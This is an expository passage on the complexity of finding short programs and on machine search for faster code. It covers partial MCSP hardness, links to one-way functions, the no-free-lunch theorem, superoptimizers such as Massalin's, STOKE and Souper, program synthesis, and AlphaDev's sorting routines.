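Shuichi Hirahara came closer to an answer in 2022, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. In the partial version of the problem, some entries of the table are blank and the circuit may output anything there. Hirahara proved that this version is NP-hard if the conversions from other problems may use randomness, and that the same is true of finding the shortest efficient program that fits a set of examples. In practice, someone who wants a program often has examples of what it should do but no complete table. Unless NP problems have fast randomized algorithms, no efficient method always finds the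 shortest efficient program that fits the examples.

Some related results rely on the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One example is *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), which appeared in July. Hirahara's theorem doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

### Hard on average

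NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method could fail on a few contrived strings and still find the shortest program for nearly all others. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connected the average case to cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse for random inputs. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example. Secure private-key encryption and digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, gives the wrong value of K^t for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, where p is some fixed polynomial.

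One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the difficulty of computing K^t. The function f takes a number ℓ and a long random text, runs the first ℓ bits of the text as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the program's output. Reversing f on the pair (ℓ, x) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could nearly always do this could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3, ..., and the first ℓ that worked would be K^t(x). So if K^t is hard to compute, f must be hard to reverse at least some of the time, and a standard construction turns such a function into a fully one-way function.

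The other half uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. Any one-way function can be used to build one. But a short, fast program, consisting of the generator and the seed, outputs the longer string, while a record of coin flips almost never has such a program. A program that computed K^t could therefore tell them apart. Liu and Pass needed a special kind of generator because an ordinary generator's outputs are so rare that an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still be right about nearly every string.

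So if encryption is secure, no efficient program computes K^t exactly for nearly all strings. But this hardness is mild, since K^t is easy to approximate for nearly all strings. An algorithm that always answers "the length of x, plus the length of a print instruction" overestimates K^t by more than about twenty bits for fewer than one string in a million, because so few strings have much shorter programs. The theorem therefore has little bearing on how hard it is to shorten a useful program, since the output of such a program is nothing like a random string.

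*Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) reports that Ilango, Ren and Santhanam extended the equivalence from uniformly random strings to strings produced by any efficient random process. The paper also gives a quantum counterpart, which links the existence of one-way puzzles to how hard it is, on average, to measure a time-bounded quantum form of Kolmogorov complexity. A one-way puzzle is a problem that a quantum computer can easily generate together with its solution, but can't easily solve when given only the problem. Such puzzles might exist even if one-way functions don't, so shortest descriptions of quantum data could be hard to find even if ordinary encryption fails. None of these equivalences proves that the problems are hard, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

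### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. This result, called the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out clever search. In their setting, a problem assigns a score to each of a finite number of candidates. A search method tests one candidate at a time without repeating any, and it may use the scores it has seen to choose what to test next.

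Suppose there are three candidates, each of which either passes or fails, so there are eight possible patterns. A method that tests the candidates one at a time finds a passing one on the first test in four patterns, on the second in two, and on the third in one. In the remaining pattern, every candidate fails. These counts are the same whatever order the method uses.

The general proof works the same way. Among all possible problems, every combination of scores for the untested candidates occurs equally often, whatever the scores so far. Past results therefore give no information about the remaining candidates, so searching near the best candidate found so far works no better, on average, than searching near the worst.

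This conclusion depends on counting all problems equally. If each of a million candidates either passes or fails, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns of results, and nearly all of them look like coin flips. In a search for faster algorithms, a fairly short program determines every score, for instance by checking a candidate and counting its multiplications. If that program and the list of candidates together take 10,000 bits to describe, so does the resulting pattern. Patterns with descriptions that short make up less than one in 2^989,000 of all patterns, so an average over all patterns gives essentially no information about them.

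In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the theorem holds for a smaller class of problems exactly when every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates gives another problem in the class. Programs with realistic scores don't have this property. Two programs that differ in one instruction often have similar running times, and a random shuffle would destroy that similarity. The theorem also assumes that the searcher sees only scores, but a compiler can read a program, detect that a line never runs, and delete it without testing any alternatives.

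The theorem does rule out a search method that beats all others on every problem. To do better on some problems, a method has to do worse on others, just as giving one program a larger share of time in Levin's search leaves smaller shares for the rest. But the problems it does worse on may all be patterns of coin flips, which nobody wants to search. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a machine from getting steadily better at finding algorithms that people can use.

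### Hard problems with easy cases

In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because good software now solves many practical cases of NP-complete problems, exactly or approximately. He disagrees with the moral of a well-known cartoon in Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness, which was to give up once a problem turned out to be NP-complete. The cartoon shows an employee who can't find a fast algorithm, but can tell the boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists couldn't either.

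The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a list of places. By 2006 researchers had found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and had proved that no shorter one exists. There are more than 10^386,000 possible tours, but the researchers didn't have to examine each one. They established a minimum length that every tour must have, and raised it until it equalled the length of the best tour they had found. Because the problem is NP-hard, no method that always finds the shortest tour is fast for every list of places, unless P equals NP, but this doesn't identify any particular list that is slow.

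A better worst-case guarantee also doesn't always make an algorithm better in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis will never beat the standard solvers for logical formulas, despite its better worst-case guarantee. He adds that "we are running out of examples" of practical problems that would still require P to equal NP.

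His exception is breaking codes. A cipher's designer tries to remove every pattern that a searcher could use, so that the only way to find the key is to try them all. With a 128-bit key, a computer that tested a trillion keys per second would take about 10¹⁹ years to go through them. Nobody designed sorting or matrix multiplication to resist search, and both have regularities that a search can use. Researchers can find out how many there are, and how much they help, only by searching.

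## Superoptimizers and program synthesis

Short pieces of machine code are a good place to start because there are few enough to try one by one. A superoptimizer looks for the best code equivalent to a given fragment. An ordinary compiler applies rewrite rules written by people and stops when none applies, even if better code exists. A superoptimizer searches among whole candidate programs, so it can find code that no rule would produce. The first one, described in Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer*, was a program of about 300 lines that found the shortest code for small tasks.

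### Enumerate, test and verify

Massalin's superoptimizer starts with a piece of machine code and a list of allowed instructions. It generates every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, and runs each one on some test inputs. It discards a candidate at the first wrong answer, which for most candidates comes on the first or second input. It stops at the first candidate that passes every test. A correct program passes every test, so if this candidate is correct, no shorter program built from the allowed instructions computes the same function as the original code.

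One task was to compute the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. The tests began with −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input, and then covered every integer from −1024 to 1024. A C compiler used nine instructions, and Massalin thought clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction program for the Motorola 68020 processor.

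Three are enough on the Intel 8086. Cox (2008), in a post also called *Superoptimizer*, explains that the number starts in ax and its sign ends up in dx. These are registers, storage locations inside the processor, and each holds 16 bits. The program works as follows:

1. `cwd` fills dx with copies of the sign bit of ax, so dx becomes −1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise.
2. `neg ax` replaces ax with its negative. It also sets the carry flag, a separate single bit, to 0 if ax was 0 and to 1 if it wasn't.
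3. `adc dx, dx` replaces dx with dx + dx + the carry flag.

| Number in ax | dx after `cwd` | Carry flag after `neg ax` | dx after `adc dx, dx` |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to a different instruction for each case. The three-instruction program has no comparisons or jumps, which is an advantage on processors that execute jumps slowly.

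Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. Massalin's first version proved correctness by converting every candidate into a logical formula, but it could check only about 40 programs per second and got no further than programs of three instructions. Running candidates on test inputs raised the speed to 50,000 per second, and the search reached programs of twelve instructions in several hours. Massalin then checked the surviving programs by hand and never found a wrong one.

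### Why the equivalence check always finishes

Rice's theorem rules out an equivalence check that works for all programs. But the sign program is a straight-line program, so it always halts, and a 16-bit register can hold only 65,536 values. Running both programs on all of them shows whether they are equivalent. The sign program is correct even for −32,768, whose negative doesn't fit in 16 bits. For this value, `neg ax` leaves ax unchanged but still sets the carry flag to 1, so the program returns −1.

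This method is too slow for larger inputs. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations of values. Later superoptimizers therefore use a solver, a program that determines whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. Each bit of the input becomes a variable, each instruction becomes a relation between bits, and the formula says that the two programs give different outputs. For a one-bit example, suppose one program computes a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and the other computes

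(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b).

The solver looks for values of a and b for which the programs' outputs differ. There are none, so the programs are equivalent. If there were, the solver would return an example.

An equivalence check of this kind is always possible for straight-line code on words of fixed width, but it can be slow because it involves deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. In practice, solvers usually handle short sequences of additions, shifts and comparisons quickly but have more trouble with multiplication. So the limit on checking such code is the time a bounded search takes, not uncomputability.

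### Where enumeration runs out

The number of candidates is a bigger problem. With 50 possible instructions, each instruction added to a sequence multiplies the number of candidates by 50, so there are about 10¹⁷ sequences of length 10 and about 10³⁴ of length 20. A computer that tested a billion sequences per second would need about three years for length 10 and 3 × 10¹⁷ years for length 20.

Fifty is also a small number of instructions, because the same operation on a different register counts as a different instruction. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, point out that Massalin reached length 12 only by restricting the search to 10 to 15 opcodes (kinds of operation). Even ten opcodes with no choice of registers give 10¹¹ sequences of length 11, and the search has to reject all of them before it starts on length 12. Checking them at 50,000 per second would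 take 23 days, not several hours.

Massalin saved most of this time by pruning. If two instructions in a row have the same effect as one, such as copying X to Y and then copying Y back to X, the superoptimizer can skip every sequence that contains the pair. This never loses a shortest program, because the search has already covered a shorter equivalent of each skipped sequence. Later systems saved more time, some of them by methods that can miss good programs.

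### Searching only among proved equivalents

Denali, which Rajeev Joshi, Greg Nelson and Keith Randall published in 2002, starts from the original code and a list of facts that experts supply. Suppose the task is to compute 4x + 1. One fact could be that multiplying by 4 is the same as shifting the bits two places to the left, and another that a single machine instruction computes 4a + b. Denali applies such facts in every possible way to build a collection of programs that all give the same result, and then looks for the fastest one.

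The collection fits in memory because programs share their common parts. If an expression has 20 places where either of two forms will do, there are about a million complete programs but only 40 forms to store. Every candidate is equivalent to the original by construction, so Denali never has to test a wrong one. But it can find only improvements that follow from its facts, and Schkufza and colleagues doubt that any expert's list of facts would cover all the interesting improvements.

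The same kind of shared structure, now called an e-graph, is still in use. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) uses Herbie, a superoptimizer for calculations with decimals. Herbie typically examines thousands or tens of thousands of equivalent formulas for each short calculation. It has to consider accuracy as well as speed, since formulas that are equal in algebra can round differently. For example, if x is 10⁻¹⁷, a computer using standard double-precision numbers rounds both 1 + x and 1 − x to 1, so it calculates log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) as 0, when the true value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Herbie's replacement is slower but accurate, because it uses a library function that computes log(1 + x) without first adding x to 1.

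### Searching once and storing the results

Massalin's search could take hours to improve one fragment. In *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), Bansal and Aiken proposed doing the search once and storing the results as rewrite rules. A peephole optimizer moves a small window along a program and replaces the instructions in the window whenever it has a rule for them. In ordinary compilers, people write a few hundred such rules by hand. Bansal and Aiken collected short sequences that occur in compiled programs and searched for a more efficient equivalent of each.

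The x86 processor has so many instructions that there are 162 billion sequences of only three. Many of these differ only in the names of their registers. With eight registers, there are 56 ways to copy one register to another, and one of them can stand for all. Removing such duplicates, along with some pruning, reduced the number of sequences to 3.1 billion. Searching them at 500,000 per second takes less than two hours. But a fourth instruction would multiply the number by roughly 2,600, so searching sequences of four would take one processor about six months.

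Bansal and Aiken ran every candidate on test inputs and gave those that passed to a solver. Unlike Massalin, they found a number of pairs of programs that passed the tests but were not equivalent. Some of these programs checked whether two registers were equal. Random test values almost never make them equal, but the solver considers every value.

The system learned about 2,100 rules for speed and 3,000 for code size. On short calculations that run through large arrays, the optimized code ran between 1.7 and 10 times as fast as the output of the GCC compiler, partly because the search found good uses for instructions that process several numbers at once. Complete programs, such as a chess program and a compression utility, sped up by only 1 to 5 percent, and by less than 1 percent when Bansal and Aiken started from the output of Intel's compiler. Much of a complete program's running time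 is spent on work that no three-instruction replacement can speed up.

### Random changes

Searching a window of a few instructions also misses improvements that require changing many instructions at once. Schkufza and colleagues give an example from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code multiplies two numbers to get a 128-bit product, then adds two more numbers to it. GCC splits the product into four smaller multiplications and combines the results, although the processor can do the whole multiplication with one instruction. No series of short replacements turns GCC's version into one that uses that instruction.

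Their superoptimizer, STOKE, searches by making random changes to a program. It gives each program R a cost

c(R) = (errors on test inputs) + (estimated running time),

where it measures errors by counting the output bits that are wrong. If the right answer is 8, which is 1000 in binary, then 9 (1001) has one wrong bit and 7 (0111) has four. This gives the search some sense of direction, because a program can be almost correct. STOKE accepts every change that lowers the cost. It accepts a change that raises the cost by d with probability

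e^(−βd),

where β is a constant. With β = 1, it accepts a rise of 1 about 37 percent of the time, but a rise of 10 only about once in 22,000 attempts. Occasionally accepting a worse program lets the search pass through wrong or slow programs on the way to a better one.

STOKE guides its search with test inputs because a solver would be too slow. Schkufza and colleagues estimated that a solver could check well under 100 candidates per second on their benchmarks, so STOKE checks only promising programs for equivalence. For the OpenSSL code, it found an 11-instruction program that was 16 lines shorter than GCC's, ran 1.6 times as fast, and slightly beat the version experts had written by hand. The processor's roughly 400 opcodes allow about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences of that length, before counting the choice of registers, which is too many for an exhaustive search. The researchers believed the program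 was the fastest possible, but a random search can't establish that.

### Improving a compiler from the inside

Most compilers first translate a program into an intermediate language that doesn't depend on a particular processor, so an improvement found there can help programs in many source languages and on many machines. Souper is a superoptimizer for the intermediate language of LLVM, a compiler framework that many programming languages use. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) shows one of its simplest discoveries. When the compiler has worked out that a variable is never 0, Souper replaces a check that the variable is not 0 with the constant "true". The replacement would be wrong in general, but the solver can prove it correct from what the compiler has established about the surrounding code.

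*Souper* (2017) reports that the system derived many optimizations that LLVM lacked, and that developers added some of them to LLVM by hand. Microsoft's compiler developers also found its suggestions usable. So a machine has found compiler improvements that people wanted, unlike the artificial ones in the full employment theorem. Minotaur, a later superoptimizer for LLVM, focuses on vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Bansal and Aiken noted that compiler writers had struggled for many years to generate efficient code with such instructions.

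Souper's discoveries are very narrow. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) explains that each one applies to a single pattern of instructions, with particular constants and a particular number of bits. When Souper processed the 3.5 million lines of LLVM itself, its stored results took up 362 megabytes of memory. Someone adding one of these discoveries to a compiler usually has to work out a more general rule first.

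### Building a program from a specification

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification or from examples. Superoptimization is a special case in which the specification is an existing program. David, Kroening and Lewis (2015), in *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis*, write the general problem as

∃P ∀x: σ(P, x),

where σ(P, x) means that program P behaves correctly on input x. Their synthesizer alternates between two steps. It finds a program that is correct on a short list of inputs, then looks for any other input on which that program fails. If there is one, it joins the list and the process starts again.

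Suppose the program should keep only the lowest 1 in a binary number, so that 6 (110) becomes 2 (010). If the list contains only the input 1, the program "return x" is correct on it. The check finds that this program fails on 3, where the answer should be 1. The program "return 1" is correct on 1 and 3 but fails on 2. A few counterexamples like these eliminate many wrong programs. One correct solution is x AND −x.

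The search finishes because the inputs have a fixed number of bits and the programs have no loops. David and colleagues prove that the problem is nevertheless NEXPTIME-complete, which implies that no method solves every case in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. The search time depends heavily on the length of the shortest correct program, which they call the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem. Their synthesizer solved 22 of 29 superoptimization problems within three minutes each. On average, the solutions had about four instructions and took about eight seconds to find. When no solution exists, the synthesizer can confirm this only by trying programs of up to 2ⁿ instructions for an n-bit input, which is usually infeasible.

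One of its shortcuts is to solve the problem for very small numbers first. A program that works on 4-bit words often works on 32-bit words too, and checking whether it does is much easier than searching again.

### Optimal within what limits?

Each of these systems uses its own instruction set, length limit and measure of cost, so "optimal" means something different for each:

| System | Programs it considers | Cost | What it can guarantee |
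|---|---|---|---|
| Massalin | Up to about 12 instructions, from a small chosen set | Number of instructions | Shortest program from that set, once someone verifies it |
| Denali | Programs that its list of facts proves equivalent | Estimated processor cycles | Fastest program that follows from those facts |
| Bansal and Aiken | Up to 3 instructions, using at most 4 registers | Bytes of code or estimated running time | Cheapest replacement for a fragment, not for a whole program |
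| STOKE | x86 programs without loops | Estimated running time | A correct program, but not the best one |
| Souper | Short fragments of LLVM's intermediate code | Estimated cost of the instructions | A correct replacement, before translation to machine code |
| David and colleagues | Programs without loops in a small language | Number of instructions | Shortest program in that language |

If an exhaustive search finds no correct program, then none exists in the class it searched. Checking programs only on test inputs is enough to prove this, because a correct program passes every test. For example, if every program of up to three instructions fails a test, the shortest correct program has at least four, and a correct program with four is as short as possible. Massalin used failed searches as evidence that division inherently takes a lot of computation on the processors concerned. A failed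 random search is much weaker evidence, since it may have missed a correct program.

Such a certificate is valid only for one set of available instructions. The sign function takes four instructions on the 68000 family and three on the 8086. Several of Massalin's other programs were longer on a Western Electric processor, which had no instruction for adding with the carry flag. Running-time estimates are also rough. Bansal and Aiken took theirs from Intel's manuals because measured times for such short sequences varied too much from run to run.

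Regehr and colleagues use this dependence to decide which instructions to add. Their system searches the formulas that Herbie examines for pieces worth turning into new library functions. After an expert wrote those functions, some calculations ran up to 2.2 times as fast with the same accuracy. In one case, the highest accuracy Herbie could reach rose from 56.0 to 93.5 percent. The earlier results may have been the best available with the old functions, but the new functions made better ones possible.

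### What loops change

DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for programs that don't need a loop, such as one that sorts exactly three numbers. A program that sorts lists of any length needs a loop or something equivalent, which makes it harder to find and to check.

Suppose a solver has to check that two programs are equivalent. One adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the other computes n(n + 1)/2. The solver can unroll the loop by writing out one copy of its instructions for each round. With 100 copies, it can prove that the programs agree for n up to 100, but not beyond. A proof for every n needs a loop invariant, a fact that remains true after every round. Here the invariant is that the total after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2. It holds before the first round, when i and the total are both 0, and each round preserves it, so it holds when the loop ends after n rounds.

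No procedure can find a suitable invariant for every correct program when memory is unlimited. With fixed memory the problem is decidable, because a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, so waiting for a repeat is usually impractical. A better approach is to treat the invariant as another program to synthesize. David and colleagues did this for small programs and solved 18 of 20 problems about whether a program could reach an error and 35 of 47 about whether it would terminate.

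Loops make the search harder in another way, because a partly correct loop often gives entirely wrong answers. A search that improves programs step by step may therefore get no sign that it is close. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) describes MAKESPEARE, a system that builds programs with loops from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Its programs have 32 instructions, each with one of 14 opcodes and one of up to 16 operands, which gives about 10⁷⁵ possible programs. MAKESPEARE tries at most a billion of them in one run. It also limits how often a program may jump backwards, so a candidate that would loop forever fails.

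A simple search that accepts any small improvement tends to collect special cases, such as "if the input is 5, output 25", until there is no space left for a general method. MAKESPEARE instead wanders for a long time among programs that meet a fixed score threshold, then moves to the best program it has seen and raises the threshold to that program's score. Large improvements are more likely to come from a working loop than from one more special case.

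With this method, MAKESPEARE produced a fast sorting program from examples alone. The program was a version of comb sort, a known method that compares items far apart in the list, swaps those in the wrong order, and repeats this with smaller and smaller gaps. Rosin tested the results on further examples, some much larger than those used in the search, but didn't prove them correct for every list. The time limit allowed a number of backward jumps that grows like n log n, but it applied only to the lists supplied, and comb sort is known to need on the order of n² steps for some lists.

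### Language models propose, solvers check

Enumeration treats all candidates alike, and STOKE chooses its changes at random. A language model is trained on a great deal of existing code, so it can suggest likely candidates first. Its suggestions can be wrong, but that does little harm if a solver rejects the wrong ones.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, apply this to the narrowness of discoveries like Souper's. One of their examples is the replacement

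((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 → (x AND 94) XOR 53,

where XOR and AND work on each bit separately. It is correct, but a program is unlikely to contain exactly these constants. The general rule is

((x XOR A) AND B) XOR C → (x AND B) XOR D, where D = (A AND B) XOR C.

With the numbers above, 173 AND 94 is 12, and 12 XOR 57 is 53. For 32-bit numbers, the general rule covers 2⁹⁶ combinations of constants instead of one.

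Their system, LPG, asks a language model to generalize a replacement in four stages. The model replaces constants with symbols, replaces fixed parts of expressions with arbitrary values, removes unnecessary conditions, and extends the replacement to other number sizes. After each proposal, the tool Alive2 uses a solver to look for an input on which the original code has a defined result and the new code behaves differently. Another tool estimates whether the new code is faster. If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries again.

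LPG found a correct and more general rule for 90 of 102 optimizations. It succeeded on 74 of the 81 that involved only whole numbers, while Hydra, an earlier system that searches for general rules by enumeration, succeeded on 35. Hydra often ran out of time because the number of possible rules grew too fast. The researchers also collected 62 cases that LLVM users had reported after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. LPG succeeded on 38 of the 41 whole-number cases, 12 of the 16 involving decimals, and 4 of the 5 involving memory. In one LLVM report, a developer wrote, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." The researchers posted LPG's rule there, and an LLVM maintainer confirmed that it was correct and general.

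Some improvements depend on facts that the code doesn't contain. For example, a function that searches a list may receive only sorted lists, but the evidence for this could be in another file or in the documentation. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?*, tested five language models on 120 such cases. Each model had to identify the useful fact and rewrite the code in a single attempt, without running anything. The best model's rewrite was correct in 94.8 percent of attempts, and both correct and at least 5 percent faster than the best compiled version of the original in 83.3 percent. This second rate was 86.6 percent on the 100 cases the researchers had constructed, but 67.0 percent on the 20 they had taken from real scientific software.

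In this experiment, "correct" means that the code compiled and passed tests designed for each case. A solver can prove that two short fragments are equivalent, but proving that every list reaching a function is sorted would take much more. The researchers therefore let a rewrite check an assumption like this while the program runs and use the original code whenever it doesn't hold. Their speed measurements include the time these checks take.

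## Faster sorting routines

A program that sorts exactly three numbers needs no loop, so a machine can search for better versions of it much as a superoptimizer does for other short code. People have proved several limits on how good a sorting program can be, so we can check how close the machine discoveries came to the best possible program, and what "best" meant in each case.

### The comparisons nobody can avoid

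Suppose a method learns about the items only by comparing two of them at a time. Three different items can arrive in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and the method has to rearrange each order differently. A comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can tell apart at most four orders, and the method sometimes needs a third. In general, n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 orders, and k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k. So every such method needs at least

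log₂(n!)

comparisons in the worst case, rounded up. This is 5 for four items, 7 for five, and about 18.5 million for a million.

At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so log₂(n!) is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2), which grows like n log n. Merge sort achieves this growth by sorting each half of the list and then merging the two halves. For a million items it makes at most 18,951,425 comparisons, 2.5 percent above the lower bound of log₂(n!). A new comparison method can therefore reduce the constant factor but not the rate of growth, and most of the potential savings are in the work that surrounds each comparison.

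The bound doesn't apply to methods that use information other than comparisons between items. If every item is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, a program can count how often each number occurs and write the numbers out in order, without comparing any two items. This takes time proportional to n.

### Writing machine code as a game

Sorting libraries split a long list into shorter ones and use special routines when only a few items are left. DeepMind used AlphaDev to look for better versions of these routines. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the search as a single-player game.

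Each move adds one machine instruction to the program. The game then runs the program on test lists and compares the results with the correct ones. For lists of three items, the tests cover every possible order. The reward depends on how correct the results are and on either the program's length or its running time. The game is hard because one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program.

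AlphaDev is an extension of AlphaZero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes as input the partly written program and the contents of the registers and memory, then outputs promising moves and a prediction of the eventual reward. A tree search uses these outputs to look several moves ahead, and the network learns from the finished games. The network also predicts running times, so AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated.

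The programs it had to beat consist of compare-and-swap steps, each of which puts two numbers in order. On an x86 processor, putting the smaller of a and b into a takes four instructions:

1. `mov t, a` copies a into a spare register t.
2. `cmp b, a` compares b with a.
3. `cmovl a, b` copies b into a if b was smaller.
4. `cmovl b, t` copies the old value of a into b if b was smaller.

Three items need three of these steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the items from memory and storing them again takes six more, which makes 18. Four items need five steps and five items need nine, so the totals are 28 and 46. Mankowitz and colleagues report these lengths:

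| Task | Human program | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 items | 33 | 21 |
| Sort up to 4 items | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

The program for exactly three items still makes three comparisons, the fewest possible, but uses one fewer copy instruction. Call the items A, B and C, and suppose the first step has put B and C in order. The usual remaining steps find the smallest of all three and put it in first place. Because B is already no larger than C, the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B, so it can leave out the copy instruction.

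The larger savings came from reorganizing the routines that accept lists of different lengths. The human program for up to four items checks the length and then runs a separate routine for each case. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three items whenever there are at least three, then inserts the fourth, if there is one, in the correct position. In separate runs, AlphaDev optimized for measured time instead of program length, and its programs for lists of varying length took 4 to 6 percent less time than the human ones.

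DeepMind translated the routines for exactly three, four and five items into C++, and the LLVM project added them to its standard C++ library. This was the first change to these routines in over a decade. For five items, DeepMind used a 43-instruction version instead of the 42-instruction one because it produced more efficient C++ code. The new routines were up to 70 percent faster on lists of five items, but sorting more than 250,000 items became only about 1.7 percent faster, because a long list goes through many rounds of splitting before its pieces are this short, and the new routines don't speed up those rounds.

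A simpler search could match some of these results if it had a good starting point. Mankowitz and colleagues adapted the random search of the superoptimizer STOKE to sorting. It failed to find the shortest programs for three to five items when it started from nothing, but it matched the length of AlphaDev's programs with less computation when it started from a nearly optimal program. AlphaDev kept its advantage on routines for inputs of varying length, which contain jumps.

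### Finding all the shortest programs

AlphaDev could not determine whether its programs for four and five items were the shortest. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, used a more traditional search that can sometimes determine this. They allowed the same kinds of instruction (copy, compare and conditional copy) but left out the loads and stores that every program needs, so the shortest program for three items has 11 instructions instead of 17.

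With three items and one spare register, there are 4 kinds of instruction, each with 4 × 4 choices of two registers, which makes 64 possible instructions and about 7 × 10¹⁹ programs of 11 instructions. Four items need five registers, which makes 100 possible instructions and 10³⁸ programs of 19 instructions.

The search builds programs one instruction at a time. For each partial program it records what the registers contain for every possible order of the input: six sets of contents for three items, and 24 for four. It uses the A* method, which always extends the partial program that looks most promising. It can safely drop a partial program in any of these cases:

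- For some input order, one of the numbers is no longer in any register. No later instruction can bring it back.
- Another partial program of the same length or shorter leaves exactly the same register contents for every input order. Any instructions that complete one program also complete the other, so the search needs to keep only one of them.
- Sorting just one of the recorded sets of contents would already take more instructions than remain. Sorting all of them can't take fewer.

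These rules preserve optimality because at least one shortest program always survives.

A further rule makes the search much faster but can lose good programs. For each partial program, it counts how many different arrangements of the numbers remain across all input orders. It drops the program if this count is more than k times the lowest count among programs one instruction shorter. A low count usually means the program has done more of the sorting, but not always. For three items, the strictest setting Ullrich and Hack tried, k = 1, kept only 222 of the 5,602 shortest programs, while k = 2 kept them all.

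With its fastest settings, the search ran on an ordinary notebook computer and took much less time than AlphaDev:

| Items | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

DeepMind's figures come from specialized chips, and Ullrich and Hack couldn't rerun AlphaDev because its full code isn't public. For five items, both systems examined about six million partial programs, so the notebook's advantage came from using less computing power on each one. The comparison also favours the notebook's search because people designed it for this one task. AlphaDev handled programs with jumps and found a routine for decoding compressed numbers that was about three times as fast as the human version.

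To prove a lower bound for four items, Ullrich and Hack turned off the unsafe rule and searched all programs of 19 instructions. The search took two weeks and found none that sorts four items. The usual five compare-and-swap steps take 20 instructions, so they are as short as possible. This suggests that AlphaDev did no better than the human program for four items because these instructions allow nothing shorter. There is no such proof for five items.

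Ullrich and Hack state that a program is correct for all inputs if it sorts every order of n different numbers, but such a program can still fail when some numbers are equal. For example, a program could copy a into a spare register if a is smaller than b, copy b there if b is smaller than a, and later use that register as the minimum. If a and b are equal, neither copy happens and the register keeps its old value. A complete check for three items has to cover 13 patterns, including ties, instead of six orders. The lower bounds are still valid, because a program that fails on different numbers is already incorrect. The 11-instruction program that Ullrich and Hack print and the usual program for four items both handle ties correctly.

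Length did not predict speed well. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the 11-instruction programs on the same random lists. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7, and a simple C++ version without jumps took 6.6. A version with jumps took 27.7, because a processor predicts which way each jump will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often on random data. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding jumps, which programmers already knew how to do. Inside a complete quicksort program, using the fastest routine instead of AlphaDev's reduced the running time by less than 4 percent.

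The choice of instructions mattered too. Some x86 instructions directly compute the smaller or larger of two numbers. With these, the shortest program for three items has 8 instructions. It took 4.6 milliseconds, less than any of the 5,602.

### Seventeen, fifteen or fourteen instructions

DeepMind's researchers also ran a brute-force search for programs that sort three items, which took more than three days. They wrote that it proved that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3". Soon afterwards, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

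Neri's 14-instruction program uses a loop that loads the first two items, puts them in order, and compares the larger one with the third item, which is still in memory. If the third item is smaller, the program swaps these two and repeats the loop. Starting from 3, 2, 1, the first round produces 2, 1, 3 and the second produces 1, 2, 3. The program needs only one copy of the compare-and-swap code because the loop reuses it.

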